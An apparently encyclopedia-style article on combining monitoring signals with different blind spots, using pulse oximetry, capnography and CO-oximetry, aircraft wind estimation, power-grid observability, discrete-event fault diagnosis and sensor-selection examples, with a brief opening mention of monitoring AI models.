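# Complementary monitoring signals: combining sensors and oversight channels that have different blind spots

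## States, signals and blind spots

Complementary monitoring signals are readings of one system that have different blind spots. A reading has a blind spot when two conditions that call for different responses produce the same value. A second reading helps if its value differs between those conditions. Anaesthetists and robotics engineers rely on second readings for this reason. People who monitor AI models face the same problem, because a model's actions, written reasoning and internal numerical states can each look ordinary while something is wrong.

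Hospital monitoring offers an example small enough to fit in a table.

### One normal reading, three conditions

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger and shines red and infrared light through the tissue. It measures how much of each the blood absorbs to estimate what share of the haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells) has oxygen attached. This estimate, called SpO₂, is usually above 95% in a healthy person. A standard oximeter can show 98% for a patient who is breathing well, for one who is breathing far too little while receiving extra oxygen, and for one with carbon monoxide poisoning. It fails to reveal the last two problems for unrelated reasons.

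Breathing brings oxygen in and carries carbon dioxide out. The oximeter measures only the oxygen side. On ordinary air this hardly matters, because the two go wrong together: as breathing falls off, carbon dioxide builds up in the lungs and takes up room that oxygen would otherwise occupy, a process that *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* describes as a kind of dilution. A textbook formula, the alveolar gas equation, puts rough numbers on it. At sea level, with pressures in millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and F for the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas:

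oxygen pressure in the lungs ≈ 713 × F − (carbon dioxide pressure ÷ 0.8)

A healthy person breathing room air (F = 0.21, carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg) has an oxygen pressure of about 100 mmHg. If the flow of fresh gas to the lungs halves, carbon dioxide settles at about 80, oxygen drops to 50, and saturation falls to about 85%, which sets off the oximeter's alarm. If F is then raised to 0.30 and nothing else changes, oxygen pressure rises to about 114, higher than in the healthy person, while carbon dioxide stays at twice its normal level. *The oxygen reserve index (ORI)* explains that above roughly 100 mmHg, arterial saturation is already at its maximum and provides no further information.

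Results in patients largely match the arithmetic. Wen and Fu (2026), in *Postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression monitoring in the context of supplemental oxygen*, review an experiment on anaesthetised surgical patients in which halving ventilation lowered SpO₂ when they breathed room air but not when they breathed 25% or 30% oxygen. In the same work, researchers randomly assigned recovery-room patients to room air or supplemental oxygen, and saturation fell too low in 9.0% of those on room air and 2.3% of those on oxygen. Some of that difference arises because oxygen protects patients from low saturation, but the oxygen also removes the warning that their breathing is failing.

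Stemp and Ramsay (2005), in *Oxygen May Mask Hypoventilation*, complained that clinicians were using the oximeter as a gauge of breathing without realising it. They argued that it is a good gauge when patients breathe room air, but that even one or two litres of oxygen through the nose makes it unreliable. They also claimed that much of the respiratory harm under sedation might never have happened if clinicians had not given oxygen. Wen and Fu instead propose giving oxygen to patients who need it and measuring breathing separately.

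Carbon monoxide makes pulse oximeter readings unreliable. The gas binds to haemoglobin in oxygen's place and forms carboxyhaemoglobin, which delivers no oxygen. *Tips for avoiding common mistakes in out-of-hospital diagnosis of carbon monoxide poisoning* points out that carboxyhaemoglobin and oxygen-carrying haemoglobin absorb light to a similar degree at 660 nanometres, the red wavelength that standard oximeters use. Absorption at any wavelength is also the sum of contributions from every form of haemoglobin present. Measurements at two wavelengths can determine the proportions of two forms, but if the blood contains a third, many different mixtures fit the same measurements. According to *Pulse oximetry*, conventional oximeters avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the other forms are absent.

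### What two more instruments add

A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath by infrared absorption. The main reading is the end-tidal value, the carbon dioxide pressure at the end of an exhalation. According to *Capnography monitoring during procedural sedation and analgesia*, this roughly equals the pressure in arterial blood when ventilation and blood flow through the lungs are normal. The usual range is 35 to 45 mmHg. Extra oxygen does not clear carbon dioxide, so the high level in the patient in the calculation above, about 80 mmHg, should be obvious on a capnograph.

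A CO-oximeter works like the finger clip but uses more wavelengths, enough to measure carboxyhaemoglobin directly. The laboratory version needs a blood sample, but there are also portable versions that fit on the finger. *Correlation between Carboxyhemoglobin Levels Measured by Blood Gas Analysis and by Multiwave* describes portable devices that use eight wavelengths.

| State of the patient | Pulse oximeter (oxygen saturation) | Capnograph (exhaled carbon dioxide) | CO-oximeter (carboxyhaemoglobin) |
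|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy breathing | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Too little breathing, on extra oxygen | Normal | High | Normal |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | Normal | Normal | High |

With only the capnograph, a doctor still can't tell the healthy patient from the poisoned one, and with only the CO-oximeter, the doctor can't tell the healthy patient from the one who is breathing too little. Together, the two instruments give a different combination of readings for each row of the table. The pulse oximeter doesn't help distinguish these rows, but it is still worth using because it detects conditions the table leaves out, such as pneumonia in a patient with low oxygen and normal carbon dioxide.

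The table is too simple, especially where it lists the capnograph reading as "high". Part of every breath fills only the windpipe and larger airways, where no gas exchange takes place. If breaths become very shallow, much of the exhaled air comes from those passages, and the end-tidal value can be normal or low while carbon dioxide in the blood rises. Stemp and Ramsay also give this as a reason not to rely on the capnograph. If breathing stops altogether, the reading is zero. The same oxygen supply that masks the problem on the oximeter can also dilute the capnograph's sample and lower its reading. Wen and Fu report that the amount of dilution depends on whether the tubing under the nose keeps the oxygen supply and the sampling line apart.

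Carboxyhaemoglobin shows that a patient was exposed to carbon monoxide but not how severe the poisoning is, and it returns to normal over time, according to *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning: From Occupational Health to Emergency Medicine*. A patient who reaches hospital late can therefore have a normal result and still be ill.

*Capnography monitoring the hypoventilation during the induction of bronchoscopic sedation* cites studies of sedation for endoscopy in which oximetry detected only 38% to 50% of the episodes of stopped or inadequate breathing that capnography showed. The comparison is biased toward capnography, which could not miss any episodes because it was used to define them. It also doesn't show whether the extra episodes mattered, and separating two states is useful only if the difference affects what to do next. Wen and Fu cite a trial in which continuous oximetry and capnography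 flagged at least one episode in 46% of 1,335 ward patients on opioids, whereas estimates that count only patients who needed naloxone, the drug that reverses opioids, range from 0.04% to 0.5%.

### States, signals and confused pairs

Four terms let us describe other systems in the same way. A *state* is the condition of the monitored system that someone needs to know, such as "the patient is breathing too little". A *signal* is any reading that depends on the state, such as a sensor value, a test result or a log entry. A *confused pair* is two states that produce the same reading on a signal or, where readings vary by chance, the same distribution of readings. A signal's *blind spot* is the set of its confused pairs that matter for the decision at hand.

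That definition needs its last clause because every signal misses nearly all differences between states. *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* (LaValle, 2009), a tutorial on sensors for robots, gives the example of the pad in the road at the entrance to a parking garage. The pad detects quite reliably that a car has arrived, but not what kind of car it is, how fast it came or exactly where its wheels went. The garage works well without that information.

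LaValle treats a sensor as a function *h* from states to readings. For a reading *y*, the set of all states that could have produced it is the *preimage* of *y*:

h⁻¹(y) = {x : h(x) = y}

A sensor's preimages divide the possible states into groups, and any two states in the same group are a confused pair. With a second sensor, only the states in both readings' preimages remain possible. In the idealised table, a normal oximeter reading leaves all three states open. A normal capnograph reading rules out inadequate breathing and a normal CO-oximeter reading rules out poisoning, so together they leave only the healthy patient. Real systems change over time and give noisy readings, so they need more careful tests of whether two states are distinguishable, but the basic idea is still to find the states that every reading leaves open.

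### Noise is a different problem

LaValle stresses that a perfectly accurate sensor can still leave enormous uncertainty. Using a more precise instrument or taking more readings only reduces noise. Suppose single oximeter readings scatter by about 2 percentage points around the underlying value, with independent errors. The average of a thousand readings scatters by 2 ÷ √1000, or about 0.06 points. But if the underlying value is 98% in all three states, the doctor still cannot tell from this average whether the patient is healthy, barely breathing or poisoned by carbon monoxide.

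Conversely, a signal can be noisy without being blind. A capnograph whose reading varies from breath to breath is still useful if it averages 40 in one state and 80 in the other, because readings from a few more breaths will distinguish the two states.

The average oxygen saturation of patients who breathe too little while on supplemental oxygen may differ by half a percentage point from that of healthy patients on room air. A large enough study would find this difference, but it would not help much to assess an individual patient, because healthy people differ from each other by more than half a point. Taking a thousand readings from one finger would not reduce that variation between people.

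### Redundant and complementary signals

If a second oximeter is clipped to the patient's other hand, one still works when the other slips off, and averaging the two readings reduces noise. However, the three states remain just as hard to tell apart. Signals like these are *redundant*. They measure the same thing, so they can reduce noise or cover for a breakdown, but they don't remove a blind spot. Signals are *complementary* when their blind spots differ, so that together they leave fewer pairs of states indistinguishable than either does alone.

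Engineers made similar distinctions in the 1980s. *Workshop on Multisensor Integration in Manufacturing Automation* (Henderson, Allen and colleagues, 1987) gives two reasons for using sensors, to perform more tasks and to perform tasks more reliably, and refers to combining redundant with complementary information. *Sensor Models and Multisensor Integration* (Durrant-Whyte, 1988) models sensors as members of a team and names three kinds of interaction: competitive, complementary and cooperative. Robotics courses still teach this division. In the version from Stanford ASL, a robotics laboratory, competitive sensors measure the same quantity, which makes them redundant. Complementary sensors supply different information, such as lidar for short distances and radar for long ones. Cooperative sensors together produce information that none of them could produce alone.

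Cooperative and complementary cases can be grouped together when looking for blind spots, since both remove confused pairs. In the hospital example, the record of how much oxygen the patient is receiving is a cooperative case. It contains no information about how well the patient is breathing, but it helps staff interpret the saturation reading. A saturation of 98% is good evidence of adequate breathing if the patient is on room air, but very weak evidence if the patient is receiving supplemental oxygen. Wen and Fu want monitoring software to use changes in oxygen delivery over time as an input, which none of the five machine-learning studies they compare did.

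Two sensors can use different hardware and still share a blind spot. A doctor who distrusts a normal oximeter reading might send a blood sample to an older blood gas analyser, which does not use the finger clip's optics. It calculates saturation from the oxygen pressure and acidity of the blood, and *Tips for avoiding common mistakes* warns that the result wrongly includes haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide. The doctor then has normal saturations from two unrelated methods even though the patient has carbon monoxide poisoning. But whether two signals are redundant depends on which two states they need to distinguish. The same analyser also measures carbon dioxide in the blood, so it is an excellent complement to the oximeter for detecting inadequate breathing.

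### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and likelihood ratio

Most signals only partly separate two states, so we need numbers to describe how well they do it. LaValle illustrates this with a detector that can err in both directions. The detector is useless if we know only that both errors are possible, because no reading then rules out any state. It becomes useful once we know how often each error occurs.

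The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that do. In medicine, the detection rate is called sensitivity, and one minus the false-alarm rate is called specificity. Witting, Hsu and Andres tested whether room-air oximetry could identify emergency patients with too much carbon dioxide in the blood (above 50 mmHg). *Can we Replace Arterial Blood Gas Analysis by Pulse Oximetry in Neonates* reports that, with the cut-off at a saturation of 96%, sensitivity was 96% and specificity was 39%, which means the false-alarm rate was 61%.

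The *likelihood ratio* of a reading is how much more probable it is under one state than under another. For a low saturation here it is 0.96 ÷ 0.61, about 1.6. For a normal saturation it is 0.04 ÷ 0.39, about 0.1. Multiplying the odds before the reading by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Imagine 1,000 such patients, of whom 100 have high carbon dioxide:

| | High carbon dioxide (100) | Not high (900) | Share with high carbon dioxide |
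|---|---|---|---|
| Low saturation (alarm) | 96 | 549 | 15% |
| Normal saturation (no alarm) | 4 | 351 | 1% |

On room air, an oximeter alarm raises the probability that a patient is breathing too little only from 10% to 15%, because so many harmless cases also set it off. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 1%, so the oximeter is rather good for ruling the problem out but poor for confirming it.

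Extra oxygen takes away that reassurance. Suppose every patient in the table is now on enough oxygen that saturations follow the same distribution whether carbon dioxide is high or not. The two states are then a confused pair. Whatever cut-off the doctor chooses, the same share of both groups falls below it, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate and every reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. A higher cut-off raises the alarm rate equally in both groups, and the probability of high carbon dioxide stays at 10% after either an alarm or a normal reading.

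## When a set of signals can tell two states apart

The hospital table has only three rows, so a reader can check at a glance that the instruments separate them. The same check works for any finite list of states, and versions of it work for states described by numbers, systems that change over time, event logs and noisy readings.

### A finite list of states

If two signals h₁ and h₂ monitor the same system, the combined reading of a state x is the pair (h₁(x), h₂(x)). Two states give the same combined reading only if they agree on h₁ and also agree on h₂. The signals together therefore confuse exactly those pairs that each of them confuses alone. Writing E(h) for the set of pairs that a signal h confuses:

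E(h₁ and h₂ together) = E(h₁) ∩ E(h₂)

The test is to list every pair of states that call for different responses, then strike out each pair for which at least one signal gives different readings in the two states. Any pair that remains is a blind spot of the whole set. In the hospital example, the capnograph and the CO-oximeter each cannot distinguish one pair, but the pairs are different, so none remains when both instruments are used.

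Adding a signal therefore never creates a confused pair, though it may not remove any. An alarm that is either on or off divides the states into at most two groups, so m such alarms can separate at most 2ᵐ states. Three on-off alarms, for example, cannot tell nine states apart, however reliable they are.

The test covers only the states on the list. Suppose we add a fourth row to the hospital table for a patient on extra oxygen whose breaths are too shallow for the capnograph to show the problem. All three instruments can read normal for this patient, as they do for a healthy one, so the set that passed the test with three states now fails it.

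### Linear readings

When the state consists of numbers that can take any value, there are infinitely many pairs of states, so we can't check them one by one. If the readings are weighted sums of those numbers, we can use linear algebra to check all the pairs at once.

Let the state x be a column of n numbers, and let a signal's readings be y = Cx, where each row of the matrix C holds the weights for one reading. The signal gives the same readings for two states x and x′ when Cx = Cx′, which means C(x − x′) = 0. This happens exactly when the difference x − x′ lies in the *null space* of C, the set of vectors that C maps to zero.

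We combine signals by stacking their matrices on top of each other. The stacked matrix turns a vector into zero only if every matrix in the stack does, so its null space is the intersection of theirs. A state is *identifiable* if enough data from the available signals can distinguish it from every other state. Here all states are identifiable when the stacked null space contains only the zero vector. This is equivalent to the stacked matrix having rank n, meaning that it has n rows none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

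In this example, the state of an aircraft flying in a straight line is its ground speed v and the tailwind w, with a headwind counted as negative. A GPS receiver measures v. An airspeed sensor measures v − w, the aircraft's speed relative to the surrounding air.

| Signal | Weight on v | Weight on w | Change of state that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 1 | 0 | Any change in wind at the same ground speed |
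| Airspeed sensor | 1 | −1 | Equal changes in ground speed and tailwind |

Neither instrument alone gives the wind. At a given ground speed, the GPS reading is the same whatever the wind, and the airspeed reading doesn't change if ground speed and tailwind both rise by 10 knots. But any change in ground speed or wind changes at least one of the two readings, so the stacked matrix has rank 2. If the GPS shows 100 knots and the airspeed sensor shows 120, then 100 − w = 120 and w = −20, a headwind of 20 knots. Replacing the airspeed sensor with a second GPS receiver would repeat the row (1, 0) and leave the rank at 1.

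Now suppose the airspeed sensor may read too high by some unknown amount b. The state has three entries, v, w and b, and the airspeed reading becomes v − w + b. Two readings cannot give a rank of 3. An equal rise in w and b changes neither reading, so readings of 100 and 120 fit both a headwind of 20 knots with an accurate sensor and still air with a sensor that reads 20 knots too high.

The readings still determine v and w − b, since every state that fits them has the same values for both. A set of signals with a blind spot is good enough when the decision depends only on quantities that the readings determine.

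### Systems that change over time

When a system moves according to a known rule, a later reading can do the work of another sensor. Suppose the state at each step follows from the one before by x₁ = Ax₀, x₂ = Ax₁ and so on. The readings are then

y₀ = Cx₀, y₁ = CAx₀, y₂ = CA²x₀, …

Each of these is a linear reading of the starting state x₀, so the null-space test applies to the stack:

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

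with the semicolons separating blocks that sit one above the other. This is the *observability matrix* of Rudolf Kalman, who introduced the idea in the early 1960s. The system is *observable*, which means that its record of readings makes its state identifiable, if and only if O has rank n. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, explain the condition by noting that, with n independent rows, some combination of the outputs gives each of the n state variables. The stack can stop after n blocks because of a theorem in algebra, named after Cayley and Hamilton, by which Aⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A. Any later block repeats what is already there.

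If the state changes continuously, successive time derivatives of the reading replace the later readings, and the matrix is the same. Known inputs, such as a throttle setting, do not affect the test in a linear system, because one can calculate their effect and subtract it.

A car moving along a straight road at constant speed is a simple example. Its state is its position p and speed s, and with one reading per second, p grows by s at each step. A position sensor has C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1), so two readings give rank 2. If the car is at 100 metres and then at 103, its speed is 3 metres per second. A speed sensor has C = (0, 1) and CA = (0, 1), and every further row is the same, so its rank stays at 1. Adding up the speeds gives the distance travelled, but cars that start in different places and move at the same speed produce identical records. A single position reading at any moment would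 remove the ambiguity for the whole trip.

The gain from waiting comes entirely from the rule A. If the state never changes, every block of O equals C, and a long record gives no more information than one noiseless reading. If the rule is wrong because the car braked between the two readings, the calculated speed is an average that may not match the car's speed at either reading.

A power grid offers a less obvious version of the speed sensor's problem. A *bus* is a point in the grid where generators, loads and lines connect. Its *voltage angle* is the amount by which its alternating voltage runs ahead of a common reference, and a deviation in frequency makes that angle drift. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Hybrid System Modeling and State Estimation of Modern Power Systems*, analyse a standard test system with five buses, two of which have generators. The state has four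 entries, the deviations of the angle δ and the frequency ω from their normal values at each generator. Near normal operation, leaving out inputs and loads, their model is:

- rate of change of δ₁ = ω₁
- rate of change of ω₁ = 7.79 (δ₁ − δ₂) − 0.105 ω₁
- rate of change of δ₂ = ω₂
- rate of change of ω₂ = −20.39 (δ₁ − δ₂) − 0.178 ω₂

Suppose the only sensor measures ω₁. The rate at which ω₁ changes gives the difference between the voltage angles, and the rate at which that difference changes gives ω₂. One sensor therefore determines three quantities, and the observability matrix has rank 3 out of 4. The angles enter the equations only through their difference, so shifting both by the same amount never changes either frequency. These equal shifts make up the whole null space, and a second frequency sensor at the other generator would not detect them either.

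Yuan and colleagues compare four pairs of sensors by whether the full state is observable:

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Both working | Only sensor 1 working | Only sensor 2 working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle at generator 1 | Angle at generator 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Angle at generator 1 | Frequency at generator 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angle at generator 1 | Frequency at generator 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
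| Frequency at generator 1 | Frequency at generator 2 | No | No | No |

In this model one angle sensor is enough, so the other sensor serves mainly as a backup. A second angle sensor backs up the first completely. A frequency sensor is cheaper, since grids usually have one already, but it recovers only three of the four dimensions when the angle sensor fails. It still recovers the angle difference, which power flows in the model depend on, but an operator who needs each angle relative to a common time standard still needs an angle sensor.

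Signals can be complementary even if they arrive at different times. Yuan and colleagues calculate an observability matrix for each combination of working sensors and stack these matrices into a larger one. They prove that if the larger matrix has full rank, an estimator can recover the state even though some of the combinations could not determine it on their own. The proof assumes that outages occur independently from one interval to the next, that the intervals are short enough and that the estimator has a record of which sensors are working. In each interval, the estimator corrects the part of the state that the working sensors reveal and uses the model to predict the rest.

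For nonlinear systems the rank test uses a matrix of derivatives in place of O. What it rules out is a symmetry, a way of changing the state that leaves the whole record the same. Liu and Barabási give an example with four variables and a sensor on x₁:

- rate of change of x₁ = x₂x₄ + u, where u is a known input
- rate of change of x₂ = x₂x₃
- x₃ and x₄ stay constant

Doubling x₂ and halving x₄ leaves their product unchanged. The product also matches at every later time, because x₂ grows by the same percentage whatever its size, so the record of x₁ is identical in both cases. Unless x₂ is zero, adding a sensor on x₂ would distinguish the two states, because dividing the product by x₂ gives x₄.

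Signals from a nonlinear system can also narrow its state to a few possibilities. For example, a sensor that measures the square of a velocity gives the speed but leaves two possible directions. Liu and Barabási call a system locally observable if finitely many histories fit the record, and globally observable if only one does.

### Sequences of events

Many monitoring records are lists of events, with no numbers to put in a matrix. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Michigan worked with Johnson Controls, which made heating and ventilation systems, on finding faults in equipment that had few sensors and was hard to reach. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, recount how this work led Meera Sampath and colleagues to define *diagnosability* in 1995. A fault is diagnosable if an observer of the log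 can detect every occurrence with certainty within some fixed number of later events. The observer can be certain once every possible run of the system that matches the log contains the fault.

One of the systems Sampath and colleagues studied had a pump, a valve and a heating coil, with a flow sensor and a pressure sensor at the pump. In a simplified version, suppose the valve sticks closed and the log contains only the controller's commands. Runs with a stuck valve and runs with a working one then produce the same log indefinitely, so the fault is not diagnosable. With a flow sensor, an "open" command that produces no flow shows that the valve or the pump is broken. The pressure sensor shows which, because a running pump still produces pressure behind a closed valve and a failed pump does not. They could model faulty sensors in the same way, as further events that the log does not record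 directly.

The bound on the number of events is a strict requirement. If the controller can leave the heating off indefinitely while it logs fan commands, the valve may stay stuck undetected through any number of events. The fault is then not diagnosable, even though these sensors would expose it the first time someone wanted heat. The original test looked for loops in which a normal run and a faulty run can continue forever with matching logs. In the early 2000s two groups independently found a simpler way to search for these loops. They ran two copies of the model side by side, kept only pairs of runs with identical logs, and checked whether one run could contain the fault while the other did not. Lafortune and colleagues note that this takes polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a power of the model's size.

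Someone with a secret to keep wants observers to be unable to tell the states apart. A system is *opaque* if, for every run that would reveal the secret to an observer who saw everything, there is another run that would not reveal it and produces the same log. Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of non-diagnosability, and engineers use it to specify security and privacy.

Merging logs can distinguish runs that look the same in each log alone. For example, if one log records only that a door opened and another records only that an alarm was switched off, neither shows which happened first, but merging them does if their timestamps are reliable. The intersection rule gives the right answer only if the analyst counts the order of events across logs as a separate signal.

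### Noisy readings

If readings vary by chance, two states are distinguishable when they produce different distributions of readings. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities of a reading y under the two states, and define the overlap

r = Σ √(P(y) × Q(y)), summed over all possible readings.

The overlap r is 1 if the distributions are identical and less than 1 otherwise. If the two states are equally likely and the n readings are independent, the best decision rule errs with probability at most ½rⁿ, a standard result in statistics. So if the distributions differ at all, the probability of error falls exponentially as readings accumulate.

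Suppose a weak alarm sounds in 60% of readings under one state and 40% under the other, an overlap of about 0.98. A decision based on one reading is wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote over 101 independent readings is wrong about 2% of the time, and over 401 readings, less than 0.01%. If the alarm sounded at the same rate under both states, no number of readings would do better than chance.

The exponential fall depends on the readings being independent. If every pair of readings has a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because one badly fitted sensor produced them all, the average of a thousand readings is about as precise as the average of ten independent ones, and further readings hardly improve it.

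With noise, the intersection rule holds in only one direction. If two signals jointly confuse a pair of states, each signal confuses that pair on its own. But two signals can each confuse a pair and still separate it jointly, because the relation between their readings may differ between the states. For example, suppose a steady hiss comes from either the left or the right and is equally loud at both ears. The sound at each ear has the same distribution in both cases, but it reaches the nearer ear slightly earlier, so the delay between the two recordings gives the direction. The analyst therefore has to compare the joint distributions of the readings. Comparing the signals one at a time is enough only when their errors are independent within each state.

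### Formal and practical observability

The rank doesn't measure how precisely anyone can estimate the state. Suppose the aircraft's airspeed sensor is replaced with an instrument that wind hardly affects and that reads v − 0.01w. The stacked matrix still has rank 2, so the wind is still identifiable. To find it, the pilot subtracts this reading from the GPS speed and multiplies the difference by 100. If each instrument has an independent error of about 1 knot, the error in the wind is about 141 knots, compared with about 1.4 knots with the original airspeed sensor.

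The eigenvalues of CᵀC, the stacked matrix multiplied by its transpose, measure this weakness. A zero eigenvalue means some change of state is invisible, and a tiny one means some change is nearly invisible. When the readings have independent errors of the same size, the error of the state estimate in the weakest direction is that size divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.38 for the GPS with the real airspeed sensor and 0.00005 for the GPS with the insensitive one.

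For systems that change over time, the length of the record also matters. A position sensor with an error of 5 metres, read twice one second apart, gives speed to within about 7 metres per second, which is too imprecise to tell whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still. If the readings are 100 seconds apart, the error shrinks to 0.07 metres per second, provided the pedestrian kept the same speed throughout. The observability matrix has rank 2 in both cases, so its rank does not reflect this difference in accuracy.

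Researchers disagree about how far formal tests can guide the monitoring of large networks. Liu and Barabási recommend a test that needs only a diagram of which variables affect which. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the second appears in the first one's equation. Variables that can reach each other along the arrows form a group, and any group that no arrow enters from outside must contain a sensor. In their review, they report a proof that these sensors are necessary and say that they are almost always sufficient in large nonlinear systems.

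*State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks* (Haber, Molnar and Motter, 2017) tests whether sensors that satisfy this condition are enough to calculate the state. The test used simulated weights joined by springs, and the task was to calculate the starting position and velocity of every weight from position readings of a few. The diagram forms a single group in each of these networks, so one sensor should be enough. With two weights and linear forces, one sensor was enough, whichever weight it measured. With nonlinear forces, the calculation worked only when the sensor measured the smaller weight. Networks of four weights needed at least two sensors, and the right places for them changed with the weights and springs even when the diagram stayed the same.

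Haber and colleagues' simulations of burning hydrogen and natural gas supported this conclusion. The natural gas model has 53 substances and 325 reactions, and all the substances except argon, which is inert, form one group. The accuracy of the estimates depended on how many substances they measured and for how long. Sensors they chose using the eigenvalues of the nonlinear counterpart of CᵀC gave much more accurate estimates than random sets that met the diagram's condition.

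These results show that passing the diagram test is weak evidence that a monitor will work. They don't refute the test, which only checks whether the state could be recovered from perfect readings and a perfect model. Haber and colleagues added no measurement noise. The errors came from approximations in the estimator's model and from the limits of numerical calculation. Some error remained even when they measured every variable, and real sensors would normally add to it.

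The power grid example also shows that sensors can pass the rank test and still perform poorly. Either angle sensor alone makes the state observable, but when Yuan and colleagues simulated a network that delivered only 80% of each sensor's data, the estimator could lose track of the state. If the losses are independent, no data arrives from either sensor in 4% of intervals. The model grid is also unstable, and an uncorrected error in its fastest-growing direction increases nearly 190-fold in one second. Making the estimator respond more strongly to each reading helps it recover faster after a gap, but in the simulations this left larger lasting errors because it also let more measurement noise into the estimate.

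## Choosing which signal to add

When a team can add only one more signal, the candidate that made the fewest errors when tested on its own may not be the best choice. The information theorist Thomas Cover showed in 1974 that the best pair of independent measurements need not include the best single measurement.

### The best pair can leave out the best signal

Imagine a water company that wants to know which of its pipes leak, when half of them do. A pressure gauge raises an alarm for 80% of leaking pipes and 20% of intact ones. An inspector who walks the route finds a puddle above 50% of leaking pipes and never above an intact one. Assume for now that all errors are independent. With the best decision rule for each set of signals, the mistakes per 1,000 pipes are:

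| Signals | Leaks missed | Intact pipes flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| One inspector | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Two gauges | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One gauge and one inspector | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Two inspectors | 125 | 0 | 125 |

The gauge is the best single signal, but two inspectors are the best pair. A second gauge doesn't reduce the total number of missed leaks and false alarms. When two gauges disagree, a leak is exactly as likely as no leak, so the company can only trade missed leaks for false alarms. A second inspector finds half of the leaks that the first one missed and adds no false alarms.

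The overlap r from the previous section gives the right order for the pairs. It is 0.8 for the gauge and about 0.71 for the inspector. The overlaps of independent readings multiply, so r is 0.64 for two gauges, 0.57 for the mixed pair and 0.5 for two inspectors. However, r gives the wrong order for the single signals, because it describes how fast errors fall as readings accumulate and is only a rough guide to the error from one reading.

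Both inspectors look for puddles, so they are redundant signals. They do well here only because each misses leaks by chance. Suppose half of the leaks drain underground and never form a puddle. One inspector still finds 50% of leaks, but a second finds no more. The pair then makes 250 mistakes, while the gauge with one inspector makes 150 and becomes the best choice. The company therefore needs to know why the inspector misses leaks, which the detection rate doesn't show.

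### Covering the confused pairs

If signals miss things because of blind spots, choosing among them is a covering problem. The team lists every confused pair that matters, marks which signals separate each pair, and looks for the cheapest set that separates them all.

We can add a fourth state to the hospital table, pneumonia with low oxygen and normal carbon dioxide. We can also add a fourth candidate, an arterial blood sample analysed for oxygen, carbon dioxide and carboxyhaemoglobin. The costs in the header are invented.

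| Pair of states | Pulse oximeter (cost 1) | Capnograph (cost 3) | CO-oximeter (cost 4) | Blood sample (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy / too little breathing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Healthy / carbon monoxide | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Healthy / pneumonia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Too little breathing / carbon monoxide | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too little breathing / pneumonia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
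| Carbon monoxide / pneumonia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The blood sample alone distinguishes every pair of conditions. Without it, the hospital needs all three of the other instruments, because each detects an illness that the other two miss. Together the three cost 8, less than the sample, so the cheapest set leaves out the best single signal. The sample would be the cheapest choice if it cost less than 8, but it describes only one moment, while a capnograph measures every breath.

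If a hospital already has a pulse oximeter and can afford only one more instrument, the capnograph and the CO-oximeter would each separate two of the three remaining pairs. The better choice therefore depends on how often each pair arises and how much harm comes from confusing the two conditions in it. For a sedated patient on oxygen, the better choice is almost certainly the capnograph, but the CO-oximeter may matter more for someone rescued from a house fire.

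With a long list of signals, finding the cheapest set can take too long to be practical. A common shortcut is to add, at each step, the signal that separates the most remaining pairs per unit of cost. On this table it picks the pulse oximeter, then the capnograph, then the CO-oximeter, which together are the cheapest set. On other tables it can miss the cheapest set, but with six pairs the set it picks never costs more than 2.45 times as much as the cheapest (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6 = 2.45).

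The table shows only which pairs each signal can separate on its own. If two signals can separate a pair only when combined, as with recordings from two ears, the team has to add a column for the combination.

### A message and its key

The extreme case is a coded message. A sender has to send a yes or a no, which are equally likely, and flips a coin. If it lands heads, she sends the true answer, and if it lands tails, she sends the opposite. Someone who intercepts only the message learns nothing, since "yes" is equally likely whatever the true answer is. Someone who knows only the coin flip, which is the key, also learns nothing about the answer. Someone who has both knows the answer for certain.

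We can measure this in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The message and the key each give 0 bits about the sender's answer, but together they give 1. By contrast, one sensor might report whether a pump is running and another whether a valve is open. If these facts are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, each sensor gives 1 bit and together they give 2.

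A team that tested candidates one at a time would keep both the pump and valve sensors and discard both the message and the key. Milder versions of the message-and-key problem are common. For example, a record of a patient's oxygen supply helps in interpreting the saturation reading. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature and dew point may each be only weakly related to rain, but rain is much more likely when the two are close.

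The same thing happens with ordinary correlations. Suppose one microphone records a voice almost drowned out by a fan, and another, beside the fan, records only the fan. If the fan noise has 99 times the variance of the voice, the first recording has a correlation of 0.1 with the voice and the second has none, but subtracting the second from the first recovers the voice exactly. Hamilton constructed a similar example in *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* to warn statisticians against dropping a variable just because it correlates with another.

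### What economists mean by complements

Economists use the word "complements" more strictly than engineers do. They start from the value of a signal in a decision problem, which is how much it raises the expected payoff of someone who makes the best use of it. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, define two signals as complements if, in every decision problem, each becomes more valuable once the other is available. They are substitutes if, in every decision problem, each becomes less valuable. (Ties count for both definitions.)

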